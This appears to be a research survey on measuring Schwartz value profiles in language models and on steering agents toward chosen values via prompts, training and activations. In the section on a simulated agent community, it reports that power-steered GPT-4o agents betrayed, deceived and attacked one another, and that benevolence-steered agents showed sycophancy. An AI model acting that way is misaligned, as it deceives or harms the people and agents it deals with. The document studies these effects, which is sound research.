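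## Whether language models have a Schwartz value profile

The agents in these simulations have the values their designers gave them. A language model has no list of priorities that anyone can look up, so researchers try to infer its value profile from its output. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of tests that attempt this, researchers use Schwartz's theory more than any other.

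If a model has a value profile, it should give much the same answers when someone repeats or rewords the questions. If the profile has the structure Schwartz describes, the model should also rate adjacent values similarly and opposed values differently. Values in his sense guide choices, so a profile of them should predict what the model does. These claims need separate evidence, because a program that replied "very much like me" to every question would give stable answers without having any priorities.

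### Stable answers

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 23 closed models and 83 with downloadable weights. They used 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey about religion, politics, the economy and social life. They asked each question in 625 contexts, which combined four kinds of circumstance (the economy, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy) at five levels each. They report about 31.8 million queries, or roughly two for every combination of model, question and context.

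The researchers had to convert the survey answers into scores for Schwartz's ten values. For every question, they gave each value a weight of +1 if a high answer speaks for it, −1 if a high answer speaks against it, and 0 if the two are unrelated. Then

score for a value = sum over all questions of (weight × average answer).

Suppose a question about the importance of religion has a weight of +1 for tradition and −1 for hedonism. A model whose average answer is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 gains 0.8 points for tradition and loses 0.8 for hedonism.

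This conversion assumes that all questions with a nonzero weight are equally good evidence, that the signs are the same in every culture, and that opinions on politics or religion reveal general goals. Schwartz would call many of these opinions attitudes. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) used three language models for a similar conversion, assigning 239 questions from the same survey to six moral concerns, also with signs. Three of the six concerns failed validation against a questionnaire designed to measure them. For care, answers about charity and the environment varied between cultures in the opposite direction to the questionnaire's scores.

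Zhang and colleagues' results for humans give another reason for doubt. When they converted the answers of about 95,000 people in the same way, power came second in the average profile, just behind universalism. In Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 groups, it came last. About a quarter of the people also fell into a type with low scores on all ten values. Centred scores can't all be low, so the converted scores probably partly reflect people's general habits of answering.

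On these scores, the models differ clearly from most people. The average distance between two people was 0.527. The closed models that Zhang and colleagues list individually were 0.984 from the human average, and the open ones were 0.752 from it. Nine of the twelve closed models were closest to a type that makes up 10.5% of the respondents and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have a narrow "value core", partly because 11 of 21 models varied less than any national population.

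However, a nation's scores vary because its people differ, while a model's vary because the researchers put the same model in different contexts. One person who answered in 625 imagined situations would probably also vary less than a nation. The narrow range is a good reason not to substitute a model for a sample of people, but it doesn't show that the model's values are unusually firm.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that models answer inconsistently. When asked each question five times, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers to more than half, but the task was to predict the emoji in a tweet, which has little to do with values. Their evidence on context is more relevant. Prompts about social norms significantly changed eight of the ten value scores, and prompts about hierarchy changed six. Power, stimulation and hedonism were the easiest to change, while universalism and benevolence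 hardly changed. Stimulation, the top value for nine of the twelve closed models, is thus one of the least stable.

A ranking task tests stability more strictly, because a model cannot rate everything highly. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used a Q-sort, in which people sort statements into columns of fixed size. It had 140 moral statements, each assigned to one of the nineteen refined values, and nine columns from −4 to +4, with 8 statements in each outermost column and 28 in the middle one. Twelve models each ranked all the statements ten times at each of two temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is). A program then filled the columns in order from the top of each ranking, which gave 240 sorts.

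Stability varied widely between models. Two Qwen3 models ranked the statements the same way every time, even at the higher temperature, while GPT-5.1's repeated rankings correlated at only 0.48. Identical rankings need not reflect firm values, since a model that copied the statements in the order given would also produce them.

Rewording the instructions changed GPT-5.1's rankings substantially. Its average rankings under different wordings, each based on three sorts, correlated at 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7. If single sorts correlate at r = 0.48, averages of three should correlate at about 3r/(1 + 2r) = 0.73 when the wording makes no difference. Random variation alone therefore can't explain correlations this low, but Zheng and colleagues tested reworded instructions on only one model.

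Stable priorities should also form a consistent order. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) found that several models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, preferred tradition to conformity in 70% of comparisons and conformity to stimulation in 80%, but were evenly split between tradition and stimulation. Suppose instead that each value had a fixed strength s, and a model chose value A over value B with probability

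s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The odds of 7 to 3 and 8 to 2 would then multiply to about 9 to 1, so tradition should beat stimulation roughly 90% of the time. The study's explanation is that the models respond to cues in the particular dilemmas, such as a hint of rebellion, rather than to the abstract values. People's momentary priorities also depend on the situation, so this objection to a general profile is weaker than it first appears.

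Questionnaires make models look more consistent. In Value Portrait, a test described in *GYROval* (2026), 44 models rated how closely replies to real queries matched their own thoughts. Their ratings of replies linked to the same value agreed well, with Cronbach's alpha ranging from 0.76 for tradition to 0.96 for power.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models answer consistently partly because they recognise which value a question is about. When the researchers reworded standard questionnaire items to make the value less obvious, the answers became less consistent. The consistency between items for the same value disappeared when they measured how likely models were to produce the Value Portrait replies instead of asking for ratings.

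### The circle in a model's answers

The circle did appear in an earlier experiment, but only with suitable prompts. In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave the 57 questions of the PVQ-RR in a single session to six models: GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two versions of Llama 3.1 and two of Gemma 2. Each model completed the questionnaire 300 times with each of five prompts, at two temperatures. For each set of answers, the researchers mapped the correlations between values and rotated the map to fit the human one from Schwartz and Cieciuch's data. The misfit is the sum of the squared distances that remained, so 0 would be a perfect match.

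| Prompt | What it added to the questionnaire | Misfit across models and temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing | 0.42–0.92 |
| Names | A title and surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| Demographic | Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| Persona | A short description written by a model | 0.22–0.58 |
| Value Anchor | An instruction to answer as a person with a certain value | 0.10–0.23 |

The Value Anchor prompt might ask for answers from a person who is "obeying all rules and laws". Its wording came from a different questionnaire, so it didn't simply repeat the questions that followed.

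The basic prompt was bound to fit Schwartz's circle poorly, because a correlation between two values requires respondents who differ, and 300 runs with the same prompt are closer to one respondent answering 300 times. Rozen and colleagues report that these runs either hardly varied or gave inconsistent answers about the same value. The poor fit therefore doesn't show that a model's ordinary profile conflicts with the circle.

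The Value Anchor prompt fit well because models gave the value named in the prompt the highest score, its neighbours similar scores and the values on the opposite side of Schwartz's circle the lowest. Averaged over all nineteen prompts, the scores followed a curve close to a sine wave, except in the smaller Gemma model.

Such a curve is enough to produce the whole circle. Suppose the values are evenly spaced, and a model asked to emphasise the value at angle φ gives the value at angle θ a score of cos(θ − φ). If the prompts are also spread evenly round the circle, the correlation across runs between two values d degrees apart is

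average of [cos(θ − φ) × cos(θ + d − φ)] / average of cos²(θ − φ) = (½ cos d) / ½ = cos d.

Neighbours among nineteen values on a circle are about 19 degrees apart, so they would correlate at 0.95, and exact opposites at −1. Multidimensional scaling would draw a nearly perfect circle. The researchers created the variety of people by spreading their prompts over all nineteen values, but the knowledge of which values go together came from the model. The experiment is good evidence that models have this knowledge, which is useful for playing a character, but it doesn't show that a model has a value profile of its own.

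That knowledge may come from texts about the theory itself. Schwartz's questionnaires and diagrams have been in print for decades, so the training data very probably includes texts about them. Rozen and colleagues suggest that models may learn the relations from ordinary text or during fine-tuning. They propose comparing versions of a model from different stages of its training, which could show when the relations appear. Researchers would also have to remove texts about Schwartz's theory from the training data to find out whether a model can learn the relations without them.

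The wording of the questions may also contain much of the structure. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, to recover value dimensions from the wording of the PVQ-RR alone, about as well as they can be recovered from human answers. Questions about obeying rules resemble questions about respecting customs, so a respondent who merely gave similar answers to similar sentences would reproduce part of the circle. People could do this too, but for people there is separate evidence that values relate to behaviour.

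Zheng and colleagues looked for structure without asking models to role-play. They first had 35 people living in 22 countries do the same Q-sort and found three shared viewpoints, which they called Empathic Protection (22 people), Civic Decency (8) and Liberty & Accountability (5). A statement's position on the human map depends on its rank in each viewpoint. They built each model's map from the differences between its ten repeated sorts. They then rotated the two maps to fit and calculated the correlation between them, φ, which would be 1 for identical maps. The table shows seven of the twelve models at temperature 0.

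| Model | Average correlation between repeated sorts | Match with the human map (φ) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | undefined |

No model scored above 0.372, and comparing the distances between statements gave at most 0.176. These are weak matches, especially since even unrelated maps score slightly above zero when one is rotated to fit the other.

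However, the human map shows how people disagree with each other, while the model's map shows how one model's answers vary. If a person repeated the sort ten times, their answers might also vary in ways that look nothing like the disagreements between people. The method also provides little information when a model's answers are consistent. The three least stable models had the three best matches, and a model that always gives the same sort has no map. Low values of φ are therefore poor evidence that a model organises values differently from people.

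Zheng and colleagues' simpler comparison avoids this problem. They correlated each model's average ranking with the three human viewpoints and kept the highest correlation. Across models, the median was 0.143 and the maximum 0.332. Rozen and colleagues found that many combinations of model and prompt produced rankings of the nineteen values that correlated above 0.8 with the human ranking. One likely reason for the difference is that Rozen's team averaged three questions per value over hundreds of runs, while Zheng's compared 140 individual statements. A model may reliably put benevolence above power but order the statements within each value almost arbitrarily. Both comparisons use human rankings rather than Schwartz's circle, so they measure whether models share human priorities, not whether their values oppose one another as the theory predicts.

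Comparing different respondents is closer to how researchers study human values. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) derived five broad values from text written by models and correlated them with Schwartz's values across language-model subjects. Risk-taking correlated positively with self-direction (0.60) and stimulation (0.58), and negatively with security (−0.78), conformity (−0.72) and tradition (−0.57). This matches Schwartz's contrast between openness to change and conservation. The contrast between self-transcendence and self-enhancement was less clear. Social responsibility correlated positively with benevolence (0.65) and negatively with power (−0.35), but had almost no correlation with achievement (0.01).

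### From answers to conduct

Schwartz's questionnaires describe people who want pleasure, success at work and safe surroundings. A language model has no body or career, so it's unclear what it means when a model rates a person who wants "to have a good time" as similar to itself. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that measures made for people may miss features of a model's values. A questionnaire may still be useful if its scores predict what the model does.

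In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) compared the values that language models state with the actions they choose. They used 56 values from the Schwartz Value Survey, such as social power, loyalty and choosing one's own goals, and combined twelve countries with eleven topics to get 132 scenarios. For every value in every scenario, a language model wrote one action that supports the value and one that goes against it, for a total of 14,784 actions. Seven models then rated how much they agreed with each value and, separately, chose between the two actions. The study uses Schwartz's list of values but not the relations between them in his circular model.

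Ratings and choices conflicted in 14% to 19% of the 7,392 cases per model. The paper emphasises the F1 score, which ranged from 0.179 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini. This score concerns only the cases in which a model rejects a value. Such cases are rare, because 70% to 80% of all responses were in favour, and random answers would score about 0.3. The 81% to 86% agreement, in turn, overstates the models' consistency, because ratings and choices that each favoured the value 75% of the time, independently of each other, would agree in 62.5% of cases by chance.

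The direction of the conflicts differed between models. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected a value and then chose the action that supported it 1,385 times, but did the reverse only 36 times. Claude Sonnet 4 more often endorsed a value and then chose the action against it, doing so 903 times compared with 203 for the reverse.

Some of these conflicts may come from how actions were matched to values. For example, making decisions for a team, delegating tasks effectively and keeping everyone to deadlines counts as support for social power. A model could reject control over others and still choose this action as good management. Human annotators judged 88% of a sample of the actions to be correct, so mislabelled actions may explain a good part of the 14% to 19% conflict rate. The study also measured conduct by having models choose between two written sentences, which is close to giving them another questionnaire.

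Song and colleagues used a test closer to ordinary use, Value Portrait, which contains 104 real queries with five possible replies each. 681 people had rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking. A reply counts as expressing a value if people who cared more about that value tended to rate the reply as more similar to their thinking. Song and colleagues calculated how likely each of eight open models was to give each reply, used these probabilities to rank the ten values, and compared the result with the models' answers to the 40-item and 21-item PVQ.

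The rankings from the two questionnaires correlated at 0.74 on average, but their correlations with the ranking from the replies averaged 0.31 and 0.28. The longer questionnaire's correlation with the replies ranged from −0.08 for one Qwen 3 model to 0.72 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model. For all eight models, power ranked higher in the replies than in the questionnaire, and hedonism ranked lower. The other differences followed no common pattern, so researchers couldn't correct the questionnaire scores with a single formula.

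When the researchers tested people whose answers they had not used to label the replies, the questionnaire predicted which replies these people felt close to. This makes it less likely that the relation is weak in models simply because the replies and the questionnaire measure different things. The method is still limited because it measures the probability of prepared replies, and a model might write something quite different in its own words.

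*Agent-ValueBench* observes models as they carry out 4,335 tasks with software tools in 394 simulated environments. Each task contains a conflict between two values that is not stated in the instructions. Psychologists checked the tasks and two example solutions for each, one favouring each value. A language model then scored the agent's behaviour against a list of observable actions. The benchmark draws on 28 lists of values, one of which is Schwartz's ten. If the tasks were divided evenly among the lists, about 155 would concern Schwartz's values. The benchmark pairs values whose meanings don't overlap, whether or not they are opposed on Schwartz's circle.

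Across 14 models, security (6.93), self-direction (6.80) and universalism (6.49) received the highest average scores among the Schwartz values. Hedonism (4.96), stimulation (5.00) and benevolence (5.23) received the lowest. Different ways of measuring thus give very different profiles:

| Respondents and method | Highest values | Lowest values |
|---|---|---|
| People, PVQ-RR in 49 groups | Benevolence, self-direction | Power, tradition |
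| Models, Schwartz questionnaires, according to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* | Universalism, benevolence, conformity, security | Power, achievement |
| Most closed models, converted World Values Survey answers | Stimulation, usually followed by self-direction or hedonism | Not reported |
| Models at work on tasks, *Agent-ValueBench* | Security, self-direction, universalism | Hedonism, stimulation, benevolence |

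Stimulation ranks at the top in one test and near the bottom in another. Benevolence is among the highest values in questionnaires but among the lowest in tasks. Some of these differences may arise because the tests cover different models. The tasks may also give agents little chance to show benevolence, which concerns people one deals with often. An agent that updates a database may have no such people to deal with, but it has many opportunities to be careful or cautious.

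*Agent-ValueBench* also gave four models the same conflicts as multiple-choice questions and as tasks. The models' priorities differed considerably between the two formats, though this comparison used only two of the 28 lists. The benchmark ranks the values with the formula that gives each value a fixed strength, so its rankings would not show a cycle like the one between tradition, conformity and stimulation.

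An agent's conduct also depends on its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and passes the results back. Three models worked with four harnesses. Conformity was higher with a harness called OpenClaw than with the simplest one, by 2.62 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.12 for GPT-5.4 and 0.58 for Kimi K2.5. Stimulation was lower for Claude and GPT-5.4 but higher for Kimi.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6. Conformity ranked third among the model's ten values in their converted survey answers. In *Agent-ValueBench*, conformity ranked seventh with the simplest harness and second with OpenClaw. A value profile for this model therefore means little without the name of the test and, for an agent, the harness.

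## Giving language-model agents chosen Schwartz values

A designer who wants a language-model agent to prioritize security, or whatever a particular user values, has to steer the model rather than rely on the priorities it shows in a test. Steering means shifting the model's output towards a chosen value by prompting it, training it or changing its internal activations. If Schwartz's circle holds in language models, raising one value should also raise its neighbours on the circle and lower its opposites. For example, steering an agent towards power should, as a side effect, make it give less weight to equality.

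### Prompts, training and activations

The simplest way to give an agent a value is to instruct it. *Human Values Matter* used GPT-4o to write two instructions for each of the ten values, one for the value and one against it. The instruction for benevolence is to care for the people close to you, and the one against it is to ignore their needs and focus on your own advantage. The researchers inserted one of these instructions into the text an agent reads before each decision.

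Such instructions drastically change questionnaire answers. On the PVQ's scale from 1 to 6, GPT-4o scored 5.48 for benevolence without an instruction, 5.93 with an instruction for it and 1.21 with one against it. The corresponding scores for power were 3.19, 5.97 and 1.11. An agent that scores 1.21 for benevolence rejects nearly every statement in the questionnaire about caring for others, which goes further than giving benevolence a low priority and is very rare in people.

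A prompt can also include examples. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, start the prompt with a definition of the value, followed by two, four or eight short situations in which someone decided for or against an action in line with that value. The model then judges a new situation.

Training changes the model itself. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce sample answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it sees pairs of answers and learns to make the preferred one more likely. Researchers often leave the original model unchanged and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, trained one adapter for each of the nineteen values in these steps:

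1. Language models wrote 1,501 requests for advice in which two values from different higher-order groups conflict, with a short answer favouring each side.
2. Other language models labelled the values in each answer.
3. For each value, the researchers collected about 137 pairs in which one answer clearly expressed the value and the other did not.
4. GPT-4o expanded the answers into full advice, and DPO trained the adapter to prefer the answer that expressed the value.

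Training doesn't always instill the intended value. Chen and Shen trained a small Qwen model to give more weight to security, but that weight fell by an average of 0.118 with supervised fine-tuning and 0.148 with DPO, on a scale from −1 to 1. Training against stimulation worked better, with the weight on stimulation falling by an average of 0.253 with supervised fine-tuning and 0.081 with DPO.

Activation steering leaves the weights alone and changes the numbers that the model computes while it processes text. Poole and Jahanbakhsh ran the model on pairs of short answers, recorded its activations in each layer, and calculated the direction in which answers with the value differed from answers without it. While the model wrote a new answer, they added that direction in several middle layers:

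new activation = old activation + strength × direction of the value.

To steer towards two values at once, they added both directions. They acknowledge that the directions of conflicting values may partly cancel out.

### A community that shares one value

*Human Values Matter* tested how chosen values affect a group of agents. Its 25 GPT-4o agents live in a simulated community with three factories. Each day, an agent looks at its surroundings and its notes from the previous three days, and writes a short assessment. It then exchanges messages with other agents, chooses its actions and summarises the day. It can commit to a factory, explore, do nothing, or spend resources to create a new agent. It can also give resources away, attack another agent or propose merging two factories.

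An agent starts with about eight units of resources, consumes about one a day, and dies if it can't. A factory with n workers produces

capacity / (1 + e^(−0.3 × (n − 6))),

which the workers share equally. The three factories have a combined capacity of 25, and this formula always gives less than full capacity, so they can't quite feed 25 agents. Attacks are also tempting. A successful attacker eliminates the victim and takes its resources, while a failed attack costs nothing. The researchers meant the community to be a stress test, and they warn that benevolence may matter less where resources are plentiful.

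In the main experiment, every agent received the same instruction, and the researchers ran each condition three times. The population quickly collapsed when agents rejected security or benevolence, but stayed stable when they embraced either value. Emphasising power or stimulation kept the population low, while instructions about conformity made almost no difference. Surprisingly, rejecting tradition led to a brief population boom before numbers settled.

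The researchers also estimated how far the population could fall before it tended to die out, by comparing its stable size with the size below which it usually kept shrinking.

| Instruction to all agents | Distance between stable population and tipping point |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0 agents |
| Reject benevolence | 5.4 agents |
| Reject power | 11.2 agents |
| Reject tradition | 21.4 agents |

Rejecting power made the community more fragile, although emphasising power also harmed it. Emphasising tradition made cooperation more common and resources more equally distributed (an equality index rose from 0.5 to 0.7), but slightly reduced the population. The best value for the community therefore depends on what the designer wants from it.

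In smaller communities of 15 agents, the researchers varied how many agents received an instruction. The average population was nearly twice as high when all agents embraced benevolence as when three quarters did. The outcome changed abruptly when about a quarter of agents rejected benevolence. For power, the researchers report a sharp change at about 75% in the main text but near-extinction at about 50% in the appendix. These thresholds are rough at best because the researchers ran each setting only three times.

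GPT-5 then searched the agents' logs for seven kinds of behaviour. Emphasising power correlated with betrayal and deception (both 0.87), but also with cooperation (0.67), possibly because agents cooperated in order to attack. In one message, an agent invites another to join forces for an attack. Emphasising benevolence correlated with sycophancy, meaning flattery or excessive agreement (0.79).

These results show that a one-paragraph instruction can determine whether a simulated community survives. They are weaker evidence of what happens when agents merely lack a value. Agents instructed against security, for example, are told to embrace uncertainty and even chaos, which is much worse for a community short of food than not thinking about security.

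### Strength and combinations

Most designers will want an agent whose values are milder than the extremes of the scale. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can express a value at a chosen strength. They asked ten models to answer 500 questions as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects something, and scored each answer from −10 to 10 for that value.

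To score an answer on a value, the final method has a language model rank it among five reference texts with known scores, three times with different reference texts. A statistical model then finds the score that best fits the three rankings. The method uses rankings because language models asked for a score directly disagreed even about whether a text supported or opposed a value. Direct ratings changed sign between models for 48% of texts, compared with 29% for scores based on rankings.

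Grok-4, Gemma-3, Gemini-2.5 and GLM-4 followed the prompts most closely. Phi-4 and Claude-4 changed little, especially when asked to reject a value. Both gave close to their usual answers even when told to strongly reject benevolence or universalism. The effect of prompting also depended on the value. Conformity hardly moved in either direction, hedonism was easier to raise than to lower, and security mostly moved down because it was already high. Steering the models through their activations gave only limited control.

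Kim and colleagues then asked for two values at once. The effects of similar values roughly added up, so when the researchers asked for one strongly and the other slightly, the answers reflected that ratio. With opposed values, the models tended to favour one at the expense of the other. When told to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, models often lowered one sharply and left the other almost unchanged, or even raised it slightly. Schwartz's theory doesn't require this, because a person can care little about both.

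When a prompt set five values at different strengths, the most emphasised value dominated the answer. When a prompt combined strong universalism with strong rejection of benevolence, benevolence moved back towards neutral. Because this shift went against the instruction, it is good evidence that neighbouring values move together. Conformity also fell under strong universalism, even when the prompt specified slightly more of it. Schwartz's circle explains this less well, because conformity is only two steps from universalism, on the other side of benevolence.

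### Matching a person's profile

A model that advises people could take their priorities into account. Poole and Jahanbakhsh collected PVQ answers from 959 people in the United States and chose 152 profiles that differed as much as possible. For each request, a language model rates the relevance of each value as 0, 0.5 or 1. The program multiplies each rating by the user's centred score for that value and selects the two values with the highest products.

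Suppose a woman asks whether to accept a promotion in another country. Her centred scores are 0.9 for caring, 0.4 for achievement and −0.8 for stimulation. If caring is partly relevant to her question, its score might be halved to 0.45, while the other two scores stay the same if those values are fully relevant. The program then steers the answer towards caring and achievement, and the prompt also lists stimulation as mattering less to her. Caring and achievement lie on different sides of the circle, so the model has to find advice that serves both or trade one off against the other.

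GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each answer expressed each of the nineteen values. The researchers correlated these ratings with the user's ranking of the values relevant to the request. Another model rated how well the reasoning supported the advice.

| Method, with Llama-3.1-8B | Correlation with the user's profile | Logical quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, political affiliation and ethnicity in the prompt | 0.13 | 3.95 |
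| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Activation steering | 0.34 | 3.46 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Trained adapters | 0.38 | 3.70 |
| Activation steering and selected values in the prompt | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Trained adapters and selected values in the prompt | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Including two relevant values in the prompt helped more than including all nineteen, and demographic details didn't help. Some of the gain came from naming the values that matter less to the user. In a separate comparison, leaving these out lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.30. The match was poorest for users who prioritized power or achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the model's cautious and prosocial tendencies conflict with these values.

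Human readers noticed a smaller difference. In a study, 51 participants rated the values selected by the prompt at 4.62 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.44 for the same values in ordinary answers. The study tested only the prompts, so the trained adapters may have had a more visible effect.

Value profiles also helped models predict group opinions. Kim and colleagues used 5% of an opinion survey to build profiles of 22 demographic groups, then had models predict each group's most likely answers. Average accuracy was higher than with a prompt that only named the group, rising from 56.6% to 59.1% for Qwen3 and from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4.

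### When the user pulls the other way

To test whether a steered value lasts beyond a single answer, Liscio and colleagues staged ten-turn conversations between an assistant and a second model that played the user. Five scenarios set self-direction against security, and five set universalism against power. In some conversations the researchers steered only the simulated user, and in others they steered both models, either towards the same value or towards opposed ones.

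The study compared four methods of steering an assistant. One was a fixed instruction, and another added reminders whenever a separate model judged that the assistant was drifting. The third added a fixed direction to the assistant's activations, and the fourth added it less strongly when the activations already pointed that way. The study covered 570 combinations across three assistants and ran each one five times.

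Without steering, all three assistants favoured universalism over power and self-direction over security. When the assistant and user pushed for opposing values, the value the assistant originally preferred usually prevailed. A user who pushed for power could make power prevail if the assistant had no instruction, but a user who pushed for security usually couldn't overcome the stronger preference for self-direction.

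Models that initially favoured the chosen value often did so less as the conversation went on. In one condition, the larger Llama model was instructed to favour power while the user argued for universalism. Between the first and last turn, the balance between the two values moved towards universalism by 1.53 standard deviations of the training-data scores. With activation steering, which makes a fixed change to the model's activations, it moved only 0.35, but steering made some conversations less coherent. A company that tests an advice model only on single answers could therefore approve a value setting that weakens during a conversation.

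The experiment can't show whether raising universalism lowers power, because its measure is the universalism score minus the power score. If universalism rose by 0.5 and power by 0.2, the measure would rise by 0.3 even though power had increased. The activation steering also relies on the assumption that the two values are opposed, because its direction is the difference between texts about one value and texts about the other.

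### Whether the other values follow the circle

Chen and Shen set out to measure side effects. Their material follows the design of *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, with 264 everyday scenes and an action for and against each of 56 specific values. A model rates the actions from 1 to 5 before and after steering. The researchers convert the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1, reverse the sign for actions that go against a value, and average the results for each of the ten broad values. One of their measures is

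relative side effect on value w = average change in w / size of the average change in the target value.

Suppose steering against power lowers power by 0.5, lowers achievement by 0.2 and raises universalism by 0.3. The relative side effects are −0.4 for achievement and +0.6 for universalism, just as the circle predicts. This formula would test the prediction well, but Chen and Shen base their main results on a different one. They calculate the correlation R(u, w) between the changes in two values across all samples, and define

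value alignment tax of u = √(sum of R(u, w)² over all other values w).

The tax ignores whether correlations are positive or negative. If changes in hedonism correlate at 0.8 with changes in stimulation, its neighbour on the circle, at −0.6 with changes in conformity, which opposes it, and at zero with the rest, hedonism's tax is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1. The tax would still be 1 if both signs were reversed, even though that would contradict the circle. The tax also leaves out any side effect that is the same in every sample. If universalism always rose by exactly 0.3, its changes would not vary and so could not correlate with anything.

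With prompts, the tax for the whole set of values stayed between 0.09 and 0.15, however well the steering worked. Gemini's gain against hedonism was 0.83 with eight examples, and its tax was 0.13. GPT-4o-mini's gain was only 0.02 with four examples, and its tax was 0.14. Under the published formula, taxes in this range mean that the typical correlation between two values was only 0.03 to 0.05. Chen and Shen don't report the tax for repeated runs without steering, so random variation in the answers may explain much of the tax they measured.

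They nevertheless conclude that the tax recovers Schwartz's circle, because the values with the highest tax, often conformity, tradition and security, are neighbours on it. But three values picked at random from a circle of ten would be neighbours one time in twelve, and the researchers offer no statistical test. They also found that strong correlations often link values far apart on the circle. That would support the theory if those correlations were mostly negative, but some were positive and others negative.

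One of Chen and Shen's cases goes against the prediction that less power leaves more room for benevolence. At a crowded health fair, the unsteered model guided families to services and offered to watch their children. When steered with four examples that discouraged power, it avoided directing anyone and left the families to manage alone. Helping people in this situation required taking charge. Chen and Shen chose the case because the change was large, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

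*Human Values Matter* tests most directly whether changing one value moves the others as expected. It uses correlations from human data to predict which values should rise or fall with each target value, then counts how many do. Across three models and two questionnaires, the share that moved as predicted was between 0.47 and 0.51. The paper calls this high, but random movement would produce about half. The test may be too strict, though, because it compares uncentred changes with correlations from centred human ratings. An instruction that made a model agree more with everything would also raise the opposed values, and those rises would count as failures.

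This result is consistent with Rozen and colleagues' earlier success with role-play prompts. They compared a model's scores for different values under the same prompt, while *Human Values Matter* compared each score with the model's score for that value without a prompt. A model can score the neighbours of its target value higher than the target's opposites even if all of those scores are lower than they were without the prompt.

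Poole and Jahanbakhsh steer towards only two values, expecting each one to strengthen its neighbours on the circle and weaken its opposites. Their human readers saw almost no change in the other relevant values, which rose by an average of 0.01. This doesn't rule out the expected effect, because a rise in neighbours and a fall in opposites could cancel out in the average.

Even a clear circular pattern would not prove that models have values organised as Schwartz describes, because some of the methods already contain the opposition. Several of the instructions against a value in *Human Values Matter* ask for an opposed value instead:

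| Instruction against | What it asks for instead | Value this expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Obedience, tradition and the security of established norms | Conformity, tradition, security |
| Stimulation | Security, predictability and stability | Security |
| Power | Equality, fairness and mutual respect | Universalism |
| Conformity | Independence and rebellion | Self-direction |

If security rises after the instruction against stimulation, the model may just be following the instruction. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's training pairs have a similar problem. Each request puts values from different higher-order groups in conflict, so the rejected answer in a benevolence pair may well express power or self-direction.

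Scores on neighbouring values could move together because the values' definitions overlap. An answer that shows concern for everyone, for instance, will probably score well on both benevolence and universalism. Kim and colleagues' mixture of strong universalism and rejected benevolence may be an example. People's answers overlap for the same reason, but in Schwartz's theory the values also share a motivation, which an overlap in wording can't show.

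Models' knowledge of the theory is another possible explanation, because a prompt that names one Schwartz value may also activate what a model has learned about the rest of the circle. To reduce this risk, researchers could train a model on examples of one value without naming it, then measure the centred change in each of the other values through the model's actions. Chen and Shen trained on one value at a time, so researchers could start with the runs that trained models against stimulation. The circle predicts that hedonism and self-direction should have fallen along with stimulation in those runs, and that security, conformity and tradition should have risen.

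## Moral conflicts that the circle does not describe

Steering lets a designer set an agent's values but gives no reason to prefer one setting to another. Tzeng and Dignum call Schwartz's theory a good starting point for building human values into AI systems, but they add that it needs other theories alongside it. Without them, a builder could easily turn it into a moral guide by the following argument:

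1. Schwartz's list covers what people care about.
2. An AI system that is aligned with people should weigh what they care about.
3. The system should therefore weigh Schwartz's values according to how important people consider each one.

### From what people want to what is right

Schwartz meant the ten values to include all the core values that cultures recognise, and he reports that virtually every item on earlier lists fits into one of them. Even if the list is complete, it is a list of motives, which includes goals because people pursue them, whether or not they should. It includes power because people seek control over others and resources, and hedonism because they seek pleasure. If a man steals his aunt's jewellery because he wants to be rich, the value he places on power explains the theft but doesn't excuse it.

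People use values to defend what they do. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) describes values as "guides and justifications" for decisions in legal, political and other institutions. A minister may justify tapping a journalist's phone by appealing to security, but whether this is a good justification depends on things like the evidence against the journalist, not on how highly the minister ranks security.

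Schwartz's theory describes how people actually rank their values and doesn't say which ranking is best, so it gives no basis for correcting a person's priorities. Some philosophers have proposed a ranking that would. According to Steinert, Max Scheler claimed that values have a fixed order that is the same for everyone, with the agreeable at the bottom and the holy at the top.

The second premise is plausible if "weigh" means "take into account", since an assistant that ignored what people care about would be useless. But the conclusion follows only if "weigh" means that every goal a person cares about counts in favour of an action that serves it. Preference utilitarians, who judge actions by how well they satisfy the preferences of everyone affected, can accept this. On their view, even a bully's wish to dominate has some weight, though his victims' wishes will normally outweigh it.

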